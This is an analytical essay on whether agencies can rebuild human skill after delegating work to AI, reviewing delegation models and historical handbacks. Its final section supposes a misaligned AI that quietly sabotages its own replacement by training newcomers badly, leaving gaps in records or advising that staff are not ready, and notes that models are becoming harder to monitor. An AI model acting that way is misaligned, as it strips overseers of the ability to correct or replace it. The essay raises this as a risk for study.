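Cash and colleagues distinguish skills, such as arithmetic or flying, from basic mental abilities, such as working memory and attention. Training programmes have mostly failed to improve the basic abilities, so they reason that these abilities may also be hard to erode. If so, people who had never decided a claim could still learn to do it. This is an argument by analogy, and they leave open whether relying on AI for decades, or from early childhood, could have a deeper effect.

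### How quickly people relearn

Evidence on relearning is thin. Few employers other than armies need skilled people back at short notice after years away from the work. The US Army can recall former soldiers from its Individual Ready Reserve in a war. In January 1991, during the Gulf War, it recalled some of them and gave them refresher training. The US Army Research Institute followed one company of 241 light infantrymen through the process.

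*Mobilization Station Processing*, a set of army instructions for recalled soldiers, allows 7 to 10 days of training in basic skills such as shooting and first aid. Depending on the person, this is followed by either about three weeks of refresher training in their old speciality or training for a new one. The refresher route takes about a month in total, much less than most soldiers need to learn a speciality from nothing, but the timetable doesn't show how good the soldiers were by the end. A single figure would also be misleading. *Individual Ready Reserve Skill Retention and Refresher Training Options* (Bodilly, Fernandez and colleagues, 1986) examines how the need for training varies with the time since a soldier left and the kind of task.

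Aviation rules are based on a similar judgement. Casner and colleagues report that American pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but only six months and still fly by instruments, which demands more thinking. These rules limit how long a pilot may go without practice, but they don't show how long recovery takes afterwards.

A refresher course of weeks or months therefore seems a reasonable guess for officials who once did the job well and stopped a few years ago. The evidence here doesn't support the same guess for someone who last decided a claim twenty years ago, under different rules. Cash and colleagues list the use of refresher training to maintain skills, and how often people would need it, as open research questions.

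The army's recalled soldiers also learned from instructors who were still serving, on equipment the army still used. An agency might lack this advantage. If its last experts had retired, someone would have to work out what to teach before any training could start.

### From one person to a whole institution

Liu and colleagues' participants had access to AI for less than 15 minutes, and the Polish doctors had it for three months. The pilots and accountants had worked with automation for much longer, but they had all learned their profession first. Nobody has studied a workplace where a full generation of staff has come and gone since people last did the work.

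Testing people one at a time can also make an institution look weaker than it is. Casner and colleagues told the second pilot in the simulator not to point out mistakes, although a real copilot would have pointed them out. In an office, one caseworker may remember the rule that another has forgotten, and a good manual can help them both. But this protection depends on people forgetting different things. If an AI system took over the same task from everyone on the same day, the whole office might forget the same things.

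Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that records of AI use show people applying expertise they already have, but can't show whether they are gaining any. Existing measurements could not detect it if AI had eroded skills across the population, which Fan does not claim has happened. Fan proposes linking usage records to regular tests taken without AI. Until someone collects such data for many years, estimates of what an institution could do after two decades of delegation will have to come from models calibrated on short studies like these.

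## How long lost skill takes to rebuild

Several such models appeared in 2026, and they give different answers about whether skill lost to AI can come back. There was little data to fit them to, so the answers depend heavily on the assumptions about learning. Most of the equations are short enough to solve by hand, which makes those assumptions fairly easy to check.

### How skill and delegation drive each other

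*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who does many similar tasks and hands some of them to an AI. Skill grows when the person works unaided and learns from mistakes, and it decays when the AI does the work. The person also compares the AI's results with their own, then delegates more if the AI did better and less if it did worse.

Someone slightly worse than the AI will delegate a little more, practise less and get worse, which gives them even more reason to delegate. Someone slightly better than the AI may delegate less and improve with the extra practice.

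In the equations, θ (theta) is the person's skill, from 0 (no skill) to 1 (perfect work). The share of tasks that go to the AI is p, and the AI's skill is θₐ.

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

The left-hand sides are rates of change. In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) is learning, which increases with the share of unaided work and with the room left to improve. Δpθ is decay, and Δ sets its strength. In the second equation, (1 − θ)² measures the loss from the person's errors and (1 − θₐ)² the loss from the AI's, so delegation rises whenever the person's loss is larger. κ sets how quickly people change their habits. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep both quantities between 0 and 1 and slow any change near either end. Huang and Vishnoi chose these factors for convenience and don't claim that people learn in exactly this way.

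If the share of delegated work, p, never changes, skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), where Δ is the decay strength, regardless of where it started. With a decay strength of 2, a person who always delegates a fifth of the work ends up with a skill of 0.67, and one who always delegates half ends up at 0.33.

When people adjust how much they delegate based on the results, there are two stable outcomes: the person has full skill and delegates nothing, or has no skill and delegates everything. A boundary separates the starting positions that lead to each outcome. The boundary contains a saddle, a balance point from which a small shift to either side leads to a different outcome.

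At the saddle, the person is exactly as good as the AI, and practice exactly offsets decay. The level of delegation there is

p = (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ)

With a decay strength of 2, it falls quickly as the AI improves:

| AI skill | Delegation at the saddle |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% |

A person who matches an AI with a skill of 0.5 can start by delegating just under a third of the work and still end up fully skilled. If the AI's skill is 0.9, a person who matches it can delegate only about one task in twenty. The limit is even lower for anyone less skilled than the AI, and close to zero for a beginner, which is how never-skilling appears in this model.

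The damage from delegating can also take longer to show when the AI is better. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a person who starts out worse than the AI and delegates to it will eventually perform worse than if they had never had it. Before that happens, the person may perform better than they would have without the AI for a long time, and in their simulations this period can grow sharply as the AI improves.

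The high-skill outcome depends on the assumption, which may not hold, that a fully practised person always beats the AI. In the model, people can reach a skill of 1, while the AI's skill stays below 1. As the AI's skill approaches 1, the range of starting positions that lead to full human skill shrinks to almost nothing. If an AI does a job better than the best official could, everyone who goes by results will end up delegating all of it.

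Huang and Vishnoi also tried versions of their model with noisy feedback, several skills and an AI that improves over time, and found two outcomes in each. In the most hopeful version, people learn by studying the AI's work. If that learning is as strong as the decay of skill and the AI's skill is 0.9, human skill under full delegation settles at 0.45 instead of zero.

The model has not yet been fitted to any real person. Its worked example of fitting uses made-up data, and it is presented as a description of possible patterns. One task in twenty is therefore not a safe limit for a real agency.

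### Recovery while delegation stays at zero

A handback that works as intended sets p to zero and keeps it there. The first equation then becomes

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)²

The right-hand side is positive for any skill between 0 and 1, so skill keeps rising towards 1. Only a person with exactly no skill would fail to improve, and decay never reduces skill to zero in a finite time. The low-skill outcome therefore persists only for people who are free to delegate again.

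Recovery can still be slow. With a decay strength of 2, skill takes 6.6 time units to fall from 0.9 to 0.1 under full delegation and 13.3 to return to 0.9 with no delegation. Recovery takes twice as long as the decline because the decay strength is 2. The model doesn't specify how long a time unit is, but if the decline took ten years, recovery would take twenty.

Each tenfold loss of skill adds only roughly the same delay to rebuilding it. Reaching a skill of 0.5 takes 3.1 time units from 0.1, 5.6 from 0.01 and 7.9 from 0.001. This is because learning is proportional to existing skill when skill is low, so skill grows like compound interest.

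The result is very different if the person still delegates even a little. Suppose the person has a skill of 0.1, the AI has a skill of 0.9, and the person starts by delegating 1 percent of the work instead of none. At Huang and Vishnoi's default adjustment speed, the person's skill climbs to about 0.3, then falls back towards zero because by then they are delegating about half of the work. The AI is better than the person throughout the climb, so every comparison gives the person a reason to delegate more.

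This is re-delegation, and a growing backlog would tempt the imaginary benefits agency to do it. A law that returned the work to people would have to stay in force for as long as they did it worse than the AI had. The law could penalize delegation instead of banning it, because in the model a penalty on every delegated task changes people's choices in the same way as making the AI worse. But against an AI with a skill of 0.9, the penalty would have to be about a quarter of the loss from a completely failed task just to bring the saddle back to one third.

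### Whether planning ahead would preserve the skill

The people in this model look only at current results. A manager who thinks ahead might keep some staff in practice even though the AI does the work better. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models this choice over two periods. A firm decides how much work to route through its employees instead of its AI. Routing more work through them lowers output now but builds skill the firm will need if the AI fails later.

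The firm does invest in skill, but only as much as it expects to need. As AI becomes more reliable, the firm needs a human fallback less often, so it has less reason to fund practice. At first, though, greater reliability can have the opposite effect, because people in this model learn best alongside a system that mostly works but sometimes fails. Singh and colleagues also cite a model by Caosun and Aral in which even a decision-maker who looks ahead can rationally choose a path that ends in lasting skill loss.

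When employees can't change jobs, a firm gives the most practice to the least skilled, who have the most to learn. If they can leave, it may favour the most skilled instead, because the chance to build valuable skills attracts them. A civil service that competes with private employers might do the same, leaving its beginners with less practice.

This kind of foresight would protect an agency against a short outage better than it would prepare the agency for a handback. Outages last hours or days, and covering them might take a small fraction of the staff needed to take the whole job back for good. An agency would keep the larger staff only if someone had told it to plan for a handback.

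### A calculation that makes recovery look impossible

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a much bleaker conclusion. They argue that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their equation for human capability, H, resembles the one above:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

In Park and colleagues' model, D is the share of work delegated to AI, α is the speed of learning, and β is the speed of forgetting. A relearning constant, ε, usually set to 0.01, lets people with no capability start learning. Park and colleagues estimate that with the AI removed (D = 0) and α at 0.05, people starting from zero would take about 2,000 time units, or 100/α, to reach half of full capability.

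The equation doesn't give that answer. With delegation at zero, the forgetting term disappears:

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)

Dividing both sides by (H + 0.01)(1 − H) and integrating from H = 0 to H = 0.5 gives

t = [ln(0.51/0.5) − ln(0.01/1)] / 1.01α ≈ 4.6/α

With α at 0.05, the exact solution gives a recovery time of about 92 time units, less than a twentieth of the stated 2,000. The stated figure equals 1/(αε), which assumes learning stays at its slow initial pace. But learning speeds up as people improve, and its pace has nearly doubled by the time capability reaches 0.01. The paper's own sensitivity analysis uses the same relearning constant and gives a recovery time of 77.8 units, which is close to the exact solution.

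Even with the arithmetic corrected, recovery could still be slow, because the time it takes depends on α. Park and colleagues set α to 1.0 when estimating how fast people forget and to 0.05 in their simulations, and they estimate it at 0.013 from school test scores. Reaching half capability would then take 4.6, 92 or about 350 units of time, respectively. If the unit in the last case is a year, which seems likely for test scores from 2003 to 2022, recovery would still take centuries.

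But that value describes how average mathematics scores in 15 countries changed as internet use spread, so it is a poor guide to how fast people relearn a job through deliberate training. The US Army's month of refresher training for recalled soldiers is a closer comparison, although those soldiers had learned the job before.

The estimates of forgetting are also weak. Park and colleagues calculated each field's rate of forgetting from a single decline and the time it took. A 17 percent fall in students' scores after four sessions, for example, gives a rate of 0.047 per session. Almost any curve can pass through a single point, so a good fit is no evidence for this equation over a simpler one. One of the declines comes from the disputed Polish colonoscopy study. For pilots, Park and colleagues treated a 38 percent failure rate on a test as a 38 percent loss of capability.

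Their fit to the school data looks more impressive, since it accounts for 95 percent of the variation in 102 scores with only three shared parameters, but much of that could come from the countries' starting scores. Three shared parameters can't explain why some countries started much higher than others, so the model presumably takes each country's first score from the data. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the school data can't establish what caused the decline, and that existing evidence does not confirm the model's structure, including its two stable outcomes and its critical threshold.

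### Whether GPT-4 crossed a threshold in 2023

That threshold is the level of AI capability beyond which human capability collapses. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people who could delegate to an AI whose capability ranged from 0.5 to 0.99. Average human capability stayed above 0.8 while the AI's capability was below 0.8, but fell to 0.16 when the AI's capability reached 0.9. The drop was steepest when the AI's capability was about 0.85.

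To place real systems on this scale, they divided each AI model's scores on four tests by those of human experts and took the average. GPT-3.5 scored 0.57. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 0.86 and so, by this measure, passed the danger threshold. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 had reached 0.96.

The lack of an obvious collapse since then doesn't refute the claim, because the threshold determines where capability ends up after a long adjustment, and nobody is measuring unaided skill across whole professions. But GPT-4's position above the threshold depends on its American bar exam result, and a lower estimate of that result reduces its average to 0.83, just below the threshold. Park and colleagues also treat their scores as upper bounds, since passing a medical or legal exam is easier than doing the job.

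The sharp drop at 0.85 also results from randomness in the simulation. Without that randomness, full human capability remains stable in the equations until the AI's capability reaches 1. Random changes push some people into the region where they lose their skill before the AI reaches that level. Real life is noisy too, but the location of the threshold depends partly on how much noise the simulation includes. It also shifts with other settings, from about 0.82 to 0.92 across the values tested.

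### A model in which capacity can only fall

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, puts a date on the point of no return. The paper argues that institutions run with AI will chase visible crises, neglect long-term work and gradually lose the people who could challenge the AI's decisions. It measures this ability as human decision-making capacity, C, which changes each year as follows:

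next year's C = this year's C × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

With full delegation and no practice, capacity falls by 17 percent a year and halves in less than four years. In the main simulation, it crosses the threshold beyond which the loss is irreversible after 15 to 20 years. Crossing it takes 40 to 50 years if capacity is lost more slowly and 8 to 12 if it is lost faster. Measures such as a formal register for challenging AI decisions delay the crossing to 25 to 35 years.

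Both terms in the equation reduce capacity, so if delegation ended tomorrow and everyone practised daily, capacity would stop falling but would never rise. The simulation therefore can't test whether institutions could recover. The paper describes capacity recovering under its most ambitious reforms, but this equation could not produce that result.

Sahoo defines the threshold as the point where rebuilding can no longer compete for money with the AI systems that already do the work. The paper doesn't give a number for this threshold, so we can't tell whether 15 years is too early or too late. The yearly losses have somewhat better support because they come from studies of skill loss and outsourcing. For example, Sahoo cites a loss of about 8 percent a year when private contractors took over British prisons.

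A check against the US federal budget adds little evidence about how long lost skill takes to rebuild, because a budget can shrink without anyone losing the ability to do the work. Sahoo reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered after the financial crisis. The paper also describes prevention as 86 percent of all federal spending in 2007, which can't be right, since the government spent trillions of dollars that year.

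Sahoo's economic argument is stronger than the simulation. Rebuilding a human workforce costs money for years before it produces anything, while the AI is already available. The same pressure to delegate again appears in Huang and Vishnoi's work, but Sahoo treats it as impossible to resist.

### How many experts are left to teach

An institution can also lose skill simply because its experts leave. If a hypothetical agency with 1,000 experts stops hiring when an AI takes over their work, and 5 percent of the remaining experts leave each year, 358 are left after 20 years. After 50 years, 77 are left.

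The agency then takes the work back. Each expert can train one newcomer every three years, and newcomers can teach as soon as they finish, so the number of experts doubles every three years. The table shows how long the agency needs to get back to 1,000 experts.

| Experts at the handback | Years to reach 1,000 if nobody leaves | Years if 5% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| 358 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 77 | 11 | 14 |
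| 10 | 20 | 26 |
| 0 | Never by this route | Never by this route |

As in the equations, rebuilding time grows slowly as the number of remaining experts falls. With 77 experts, the agency has about a fifth as many teachers as with 358, but takes only about two and a half times as long to rebuild. Losing the last ten matters far more than losing the first few hundred, because an agency with no experts has no one to train new ones.

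The figure of 77 is too optimistic because it is based on a fixed rate of departure, under which some experts always remain, and ignores retirement. If careers run from age 25 to 65, as at the benefits agency, the last expert will be gone 40 years after hiring stops. An agency that waits 50 years is therefore in the bottom row of the table, even if nobody quits before retirement.

The agency would then have to get its first experts another way. It could borrow ten from another country, if any country still had them, and start from the third row. It could ask retired staff to teach, or have newcomers learn from old files and from the AI's own decisions. It might also have to relearn the job by trial and error. If producing the first ten experts took five years, the agency would need another 20 to 26 years to reach its old size.

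Several of these assumptions could be far off. Rebuilding would go faster if each expert could teach ten people at once. But experts who have spent 20 years watching a dashboard may need retraining before they can teach anyone, and newly qualified people rarely make good teachers right away. Experts also decide fewer cases while they are teaching, which adds to the backlog.

### Britain's Astute submarines

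Two defence programmes offer a rough check, because both had to restart difficult work after a long break. Britain designed and built its Astute nuclear-powered attack submarines many years after the previous class. *Learning from Experience*, a 2011 RAND study by Schank, Lacroix and colleagues, found that both the defence ministry and industry had greatly underestimated the effect of this gap. The first boat entered service in 2010, about five years later than planned.

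The gap explains only part of the delay. The ministry had also moved responsibilities to private companies, and Schank and colleagues found that both sides also underestimated the effect of this. So the ministry was delegating more of the work just as the companies were struggling to relearn it.

Britain had help from engineers at Electric Boat, an American company that had continued to design and build nuclear submarines. This is like the third row of the table, where a few outsiders are the first teachers. Britain also still had some experienced people of its own, so the programme did not have to rebuild its skills from nothing.

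Such a gap is easy to underestimate, partly because so many skills are involved. A U.S. Naval Institute article on building better submarines (2012) lists design, engineering, construction, testing and management among the skills that fade unless an organisation deliberately maintains them. A shipyard might keep its welders busy on other vessels and still lose the people who know how to manage the design of a submarine.

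### The warhead material Fogbank

Fogbank is a secret material used in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry. The United States made it in the 1980s, then stopped production and dismantled the plant in the early 1990s. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, settled in 2000 on a plan to extend the life of the W76, which would require Fogbank again.

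The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that the NNSA recognised early on that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make the material. The NNSA planned to build a new plant early, practise in an existing pilot plant during construction, and consider a substitute.

The plan was sensible, but the NNSA carried it out badly. The new plant opened about a year late, after an unrealistic construction schedule and disagreements over safety rules. The agency did not use the pilot plant as planned, so it missed the chance to find problems before full production. It spent $69 million dealing with those problems, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

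GAO and the NNSA disagree about how much knowledge was lost. GAO said that the NNSA had kept few records and that almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left. In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied having forgotten the recipe and said that the difficulties were normal for any new production line. But it admitted that losing the people who had built the original plant made the job harder.

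Both accounts can be true. An organisation can keep a recipe and still lack anyone who knows how to make it work in a factory. The NNSA had an obvious reason to play down the loss of skill, but GAO found enough poor management to explain much of the delay without that loss.

The NNSA was making Fogbank successfully by spring 2008, about eight years after it settled on the plan for the warhead. It said the new material was at least as good as the old. Eight years is within the range of the illustration, but the match is loose because much of that time went on planning and construction, which the illustration does not include. An agency that decides benefit claims would not need a factory, but it might need new offices, working records and software that people could use without the AI.

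Fogbank and the Astute submarines are also favourable examples. Each was a single product that the government badly wanted and could pay for. Engineers could test whether the product worked, which is easier than testing whether a decision on a disability claim is fair. Programmes that a government gave up on are probably less likely to be studied in detail, so recoveries like these may be less typical than they look.

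Neither programme had a ready alternative that did the job better and more cheaply. The NNSA developed a substitute for Fogbank that GAO described as less costly and easier to produce, but only at a late stage. In August 2009 the agency was still working to certify the substitute, and was using Fogbank because the NNSA and the Navy wanted all the W76 warheads to be consistent. If the substitute had been ready in 2000, the NNSA might never have learned to make Fogbank again.

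## What the cases share and how far they apply to AI

Unlike a shipyard or a warhead plant, which has to relearn how to make one product, a government or public agency has to relearn many jobs, and it needs the public's cooperation while it does. The table compares the eight governments and agencies in this history. It includes Bosnia, where outsiders have not yet given up their powers, and Afghanistan, which was sovereign throughout but depended on outsiders.

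| Case | Length of delegation | Did experienced staff stay? | Who chose the handback | Capacity afterwards | Expertise afterwards | Legitimacy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 7 years, to 1952 | Yes, Japanese officials worked throughout | The Allies | Strong, except in policing and external defence | Intact | High |
| Congo | 52 years, to 1960 | No, 82% of Belgian officials left in two months | Belgian and Congolese leaders, five months ahead | Collapsed within weeks | Almost none in senior posts | Four rival governments by early 1961 |
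| East Timor | 31 months, to 2002, after 24 years of Indonesian rule | Partly, as foreign advisers stayed | The UN, under Timorese pressure | Good for routine work, but police and army broke apart in 2006 | Foreign judges until 2014 | Tied to leaders more than to offices |
| Bosnia | Since 1997 | Yes, Bosnians run the offices | Nobody yet | Offices work, but parties often deadlock | Present, with less practice at compromise | Many Serbs reject the central state |
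| Kosovo | 13 years, to 2012 | Partly, as EU judges and NATO troops stayed | Foreign supervisors, after Kosovo declared independence | Weak in the Serb-majority north | Foreign judges until 2018 | High among Albanians, low among Serbs |
| Afghanistan | About 19 years, to 2021 | No, most aircraft mechanics left in three months | The United States | The government fell | Junior civil servants kept working | Already low |
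| Indiana | About 2 years, to 2009 | Yes, on contractors' payrolls | The governor | Largely recovered within four years | Mostly kept | Not measured |
| Denmark | About 2 years, to 2015 | Partly, after a 20% fall in staff | The government, on legal advice | Replacement due to take five years | Staff numbers recovered, but records were unreliable | Damaged, according to one of parliament's auditors |

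### Recent practice mattered more than elapsed time

The length of the delegation predicts little in these cases. Denmark expected to need five years to replace a system it had used for two, while Japan's ministries kept their skills through seven years of occupation. Recovery was quick where people who had recently done the work were still there to do it. Japanese officials, Indiana's caseworkers and the Congo's medical assistants had all kept doing a large part of the job, while Congolese clerks, Timorese judges and Afghan helicopter mechanics had not. Time still matters because the people who have done the work retire.

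Experienced staff alone were not enough. Denmark rebuilt its staff, but the staff could not trust the records. Bosnia's officials could run an office but not make the parties agree. In East Timor, the 2006 crisis began in the army, the institution that Timorese commanders had done most to shape.

None of the eight took all the work back and kept it without outside help. Japan came closest, but it left much of its defence to the United States. Most delegated some or all of the work again. The Congo rehired Belgians within about six months, East Timor asked for foreign troops four years after independence, and Indiana and Denmark switched to other software.

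The functions that outsiders kept longest, such as the Congo's officer corps, East Timor's courts and Afghanistan's aircraft maintenance, also tended to be the weakest afterwards. But outsiders may have kept these jobs because they were the hardest, as in East Timor, so outside control did not necessarily cause the weakness.

A clear end point probably helps. *You, the People* (Chesterman, 2003), a report on UN administrations, argues that people in East Timor could put up with a slow and inefficient UN because everyone agreed on independence and there was a timetable for it. In Kosovo, which had no agreed goal, people blamed the UN for blocking their hopes. Riots broke out there in March 2004, a few months after the report came out. The report also quotes Jacques Paul Klein, who had run a UN administration in Eastern Slavonia, a region of Croatia. His mandate had thirteen sentences, which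 he could reduce to six measurable objectives, while the UN force in Bosnia had worked under at least 70 Security Council resolutions. But East Timor still collapsed in 2006 despite its clear goal, and Afghanistan collapsed despite having a very clear end date.

### Trusteeships, customs houses and school districts

These eight cases are well documented partly because something went memorably right or wrong, so they aren't a fair sample. Larger studies help with this problem. Their main drawback is that they mostly measure what happened while outsiders were in charge, rather than in the years after the outsiders left.

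*Why International Trusteeship Fails* (Lake and Fariss, 2014) compares countries under international trusteeship, where outsiders govern directly, with similar countries that had no trustee. It finds no evidence that trusteeship made states more capable. *External Actors, State-Building, and Service Provision in Areas of Limited Statehood* (Krasner and Risse, 2014) summarises the difficulties. Trustees upset the local balance of power, their funding may not last, and a UN mandate may not match local ideas of who has the right to rule. A trustee that delivers good services can also make the next government look worse. This last difficulty would be greater the better the delegate governed, so it should worry anyone who expects AI to govern well.

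Lake and Fariss measured state capacity by public services, which is a questionable measure. Krasner and Risse report from another study that, outside the most consolidated states, a state's strength has surprisingly little to do with the services its people receive. In Sierra Leone, for example, an international partnership immunised about half of the children during a civil war. A trustee could therefore improve services without strengthening the state, or strengthen the state before services improved. An agency run by AI would have the same measurement problem, since its good results would be weak evidence of its officials' capacity.

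Outsiders seem to do better when a government invites them in for a specific task. Krasner and Risse cite Matanock's finding that UN peacekeeping missions with the host country's consent significantly reduced violence. Governments able to negotiate such an agreement may already be stronger. Still, delegation to AI is usually voluntary and limited to certain tasks, at least at first, so invited intervention is a closer comparison than trusteeship.

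Customs houses are a simpler test because revenue is easy to count. From 1904, the United States took over customs collection, and sometimes other taxes, in eight Latin American and Caribbean countries that remained formally sovereign. In *Fiscal Receiverships and Charter Cities*, Arroyo and Maurer (2013) compared revenue in these countries with revenue elsewhere in the region between 1899 and 1931. They found that revenue fell under American management, after accounting for each country's usual level and for region-wide shocks.

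Falling revenue might have caused the takeovers instead. To check, Arroyo and Maurer accounted for the revenue trend in the three years before each takeover. They also used sailing distance to New York, American bank loans and American investments to predict where takeovers would happen, and the result held. But loans and investments can affect a country's revenue directly, which makes this second check less convincing.

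The estimated fall in customs revenue under American officials is hard to believe. Even the smallest estimate in the paper's basic comparison, −1.11 on a logarithmic scale, implies a fall of about two-thirds, because e^(−1.11) is roughly 0.33. The paper's country histories describe no fall that large. In most of them revenue failed to rise, and in Bolivia it rose mainly because taxes did. It is safer to conclude that American officials did not improve collection.

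The Dominican Republic was the exception. Rebels had been seizing customs houses to pay for their war, and they mostly stopped once Americans were inside the buildings. Revenue rose, but the country was back in civil war by 1912. On paper, the American economist William Cumberland had wide powers over customs in Peru, but officials he had fired stayed at work and lived on bribes, and one challenged him to a duel.

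American school districts allow a comparison within one country. States sometimes take a district away from its elected board, usually because of poor finances or poor results. *Do state takeovers of school districts work?* (Schueler, Lyon and Bleiberg, 2023) covers 35 takeovers between 2010 and 2016. On average, test scores did no better than in other districts, and reading may have suffered in the early years. The most harmful takeovers were in districts that had been performing relatively well. Takeovers improved finances on average, but not in districts where most students were Black.

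In *Evaluating Education Governance*, Schueler and Bleiberg describe the longer-term effects on learning as less clear. Later research by Schueler, described in JaxPEF's *When State Control Steps In*, found that gains were rare even after almost a decade. None of this work follows districts after their boards regained control, so it can't show how well they recovered.

### Whether outside help costs a government its people's trust

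If people stop trusting a government while someone else does its work, its officials will be at a disadvantage when they take the work back. The best evidence on this comes from foreign aid. LSE's *Foreign aid has disintegrated the relationship between the state and its citizens* (2023) reports that people in Africa who live near aid projects trust their governments less. But donors may choose badly governed places, where trust was already low.

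Belmonte, Bove and Di Salvatore (2025), in *Bad signals?*, dealt with this partly by comparing people in 30 African countries who happened to be surveyed just before a World Bank project began with people surveyed just after. When a project provided public services without involving the state, people's willingness to pay tax fell by about a third of a standard deviation. It did not fall when state institutions took part. The fall came mainly from places where the state already provided decent services, perhaps because people there took the project as a sign that the state was failing.

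Other research finds less harm. Blair and Winters (2020), in *Foreign Aid and State-Society Relations*, conclude from a collection of studies that knowing about aid does not directly undermine a state's legitimacy. Aid may instead lead a state to invest less in its own institutions, which may weaken them and cause people to lose confidence in them. Trust may also be hard to win back with better services. Oxfam's *Legitimacy* describes research with almost 9,000 people in five countries that found very little evidence that services improve legitimacy.

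These findings are compatible if the direct effect depends on who appears to be providing the service. A benefits agency that uses AI still sends letters in its own name, so people may go on trusting it for years. The indirect effect, in which the agency neglects its staff while AI does the work, seems more likely. Claimants would notice the neglect only after staff took the work back and decisions slowed down.

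### Weak states attract administrators

Outsiders rarely take over a government that works well. Much of what looks like damage from outside rule may therefore be the weakness that brought the outsiders in. Matching similar countries reduces this problem but can't remove it, because no data set records everything that makes a state weak. *Imperial Designs, Empirical Dilemmas* argues that foreign state-builders depended heavily on existing capacity and did worst in the societies that supposedly needed them most.

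Strong governments are adopting AI as well as weak ones. Denmark and Japan have educated populations and working courts, and neither is recovering from a war. They would have far more to rebuild with than the Congo had in 1960, so the historical cases probably make recovery look harder than it would be for them, at least after a short delegation. But they also have more to lose. The school takeovers did the most harm in the better districts, and officials who are good at deciding cases have more skill to forget.

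Another selection effect makes the cases look too hopeful. Governments tend to take work back when the delegate fails, leaves or angers people. The systems in Indiana and Denmark failed within about two years, while plenty of staff still remembered the old way. An AI system that worked well for twenty years would give governments no reason to take the work back that early. None of the eight cases shows a government staying independent of a delegate that did the job better and remained available. The closest is the Congo, where Belgian experts were soon available again and ministries quickly rehired them.

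### Why AI could be harder to replace

When Belgian officials fled and American mechanics flew home, the result was a disaster, but it forced local people to start doing the work. AI would remain available, at a fraction of the cost of a caseworker. The models of skill and delegation suggest that even a little continued use can stop people from recovering, as long as they judge by results. An agency would have to refuse good, cheap help every day for years and explain to claimants why their decisions were taking months.

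Rival governments and companies would also keep using AI, which matters much more for some jobs than for others. A benefits agency competes with nobody, so it could be slow for a decade and survive. A tax office would have to audit companies whose accountants still used AI, and an army might face an opponent that used AI to plan its operations in seconds. Governments could probably take back services to their own citizens well before they could take back defence.

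Foreign administrators also needed local people more than AI systems might. Cumberland could not collect Peru's customs duties without Peruvians, who were free to ignore him. The Allies also needed Japan's ministries. This dependence limited the outsiders, but it meant local officials kept using their skills. An AI system that assesses a duty, sends the bill and records the payment doesn't need a customs officer for those steps.

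Every recovery so far could also draw on experienced people somewhere. The Congo had foreign doctors, East Timor had foreign judges, and Britain had American submarine engineers. If most countries delegated the same work at about the same time, a government that wanted it back might find nobody abroad to hire, and after forty years it might have nobody at home who remembered how to do it.

By then the job itself might be too big for people. Suppose the imaginary benefits agency pays a million people, and parliament orders a monthly review of every case because AI can do each one for almost nothing. That makes 12 million decisions a year. At the old rate of 200 a year each, they would take 60,000 caseworkers, thirty times the original staff. Parliament would have to reduce the work before handing it back, and some people would lose protections they had come to rely on. Laws that AI had drafted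 for other AI to apply would also need rewriting. The Afghan army's first supply system had this problem on a smaller scale.

### What AI could make easier

AI could keep a complete record of every case, including the evidence, the rule it applied and the reason it gave. The makers of Fogbank kept few records, and Afghan officials lost access to a database that contractors owned. A new caseworker who could study twenty years of well-organised decisions would be much better off than the people in either case. But software can also fill records with errors, as it did in Denmark, and the reason an AI system records may differ from what produced the decision.

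AI might help most with teaching. In East Timor, foreign advisers were too busy doing the work to train anyone. An AI system could do the work while teaching as many students as the agency could recruit. If it taught as well as an expert, even the agency in the earlier illustration that had no experts could train 1,000 newcomers in three years.

That is a large assumption. The AI tutor in the high school experiment did not harm learning, which is encouraging but far short of training a caseworker. The agency would also need at least a few people who could spot the AI's mistakes, and they might be the hardest to find after a long delegation.

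AI can also be withdrawn more slowly. People could take over one district at a time and hand cases back to the AI if a backlog grew, whereas the Congo lost most of its officials in two months, whether it was ready or not. Indiana's gradual return to local teams suggests that this approach works for an agency, though there is a danger that the temporary help never ends.

### Whether the AI would cooperate

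All these advantages depend on the AI helping people to replace it. Human delegates often gave no such help. Contractors who maintained Afghanistan's transport planes had little reason to train their successors, and the High Representative's office in Bosnia helped judge whether it was still needed. A company that supplied AI to a ministry would have a similar interest in keeping the contract, regardless of how its AI behaved.

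The system might also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. It could then hinder the agency's recovery without refusing an order, by training newcomers slightly badly, leaving gaps in the records or repeatedly advising that the agency is not ready. Officials who had lost the skill to do the job would have trouble noticing.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studies how well people can detect such behaviour. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) describes three ways to do so: audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigations after something goes wrong. In December 2026 the institute reported that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. That would make it harder to check whether an AI system was training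 its successors honestly.

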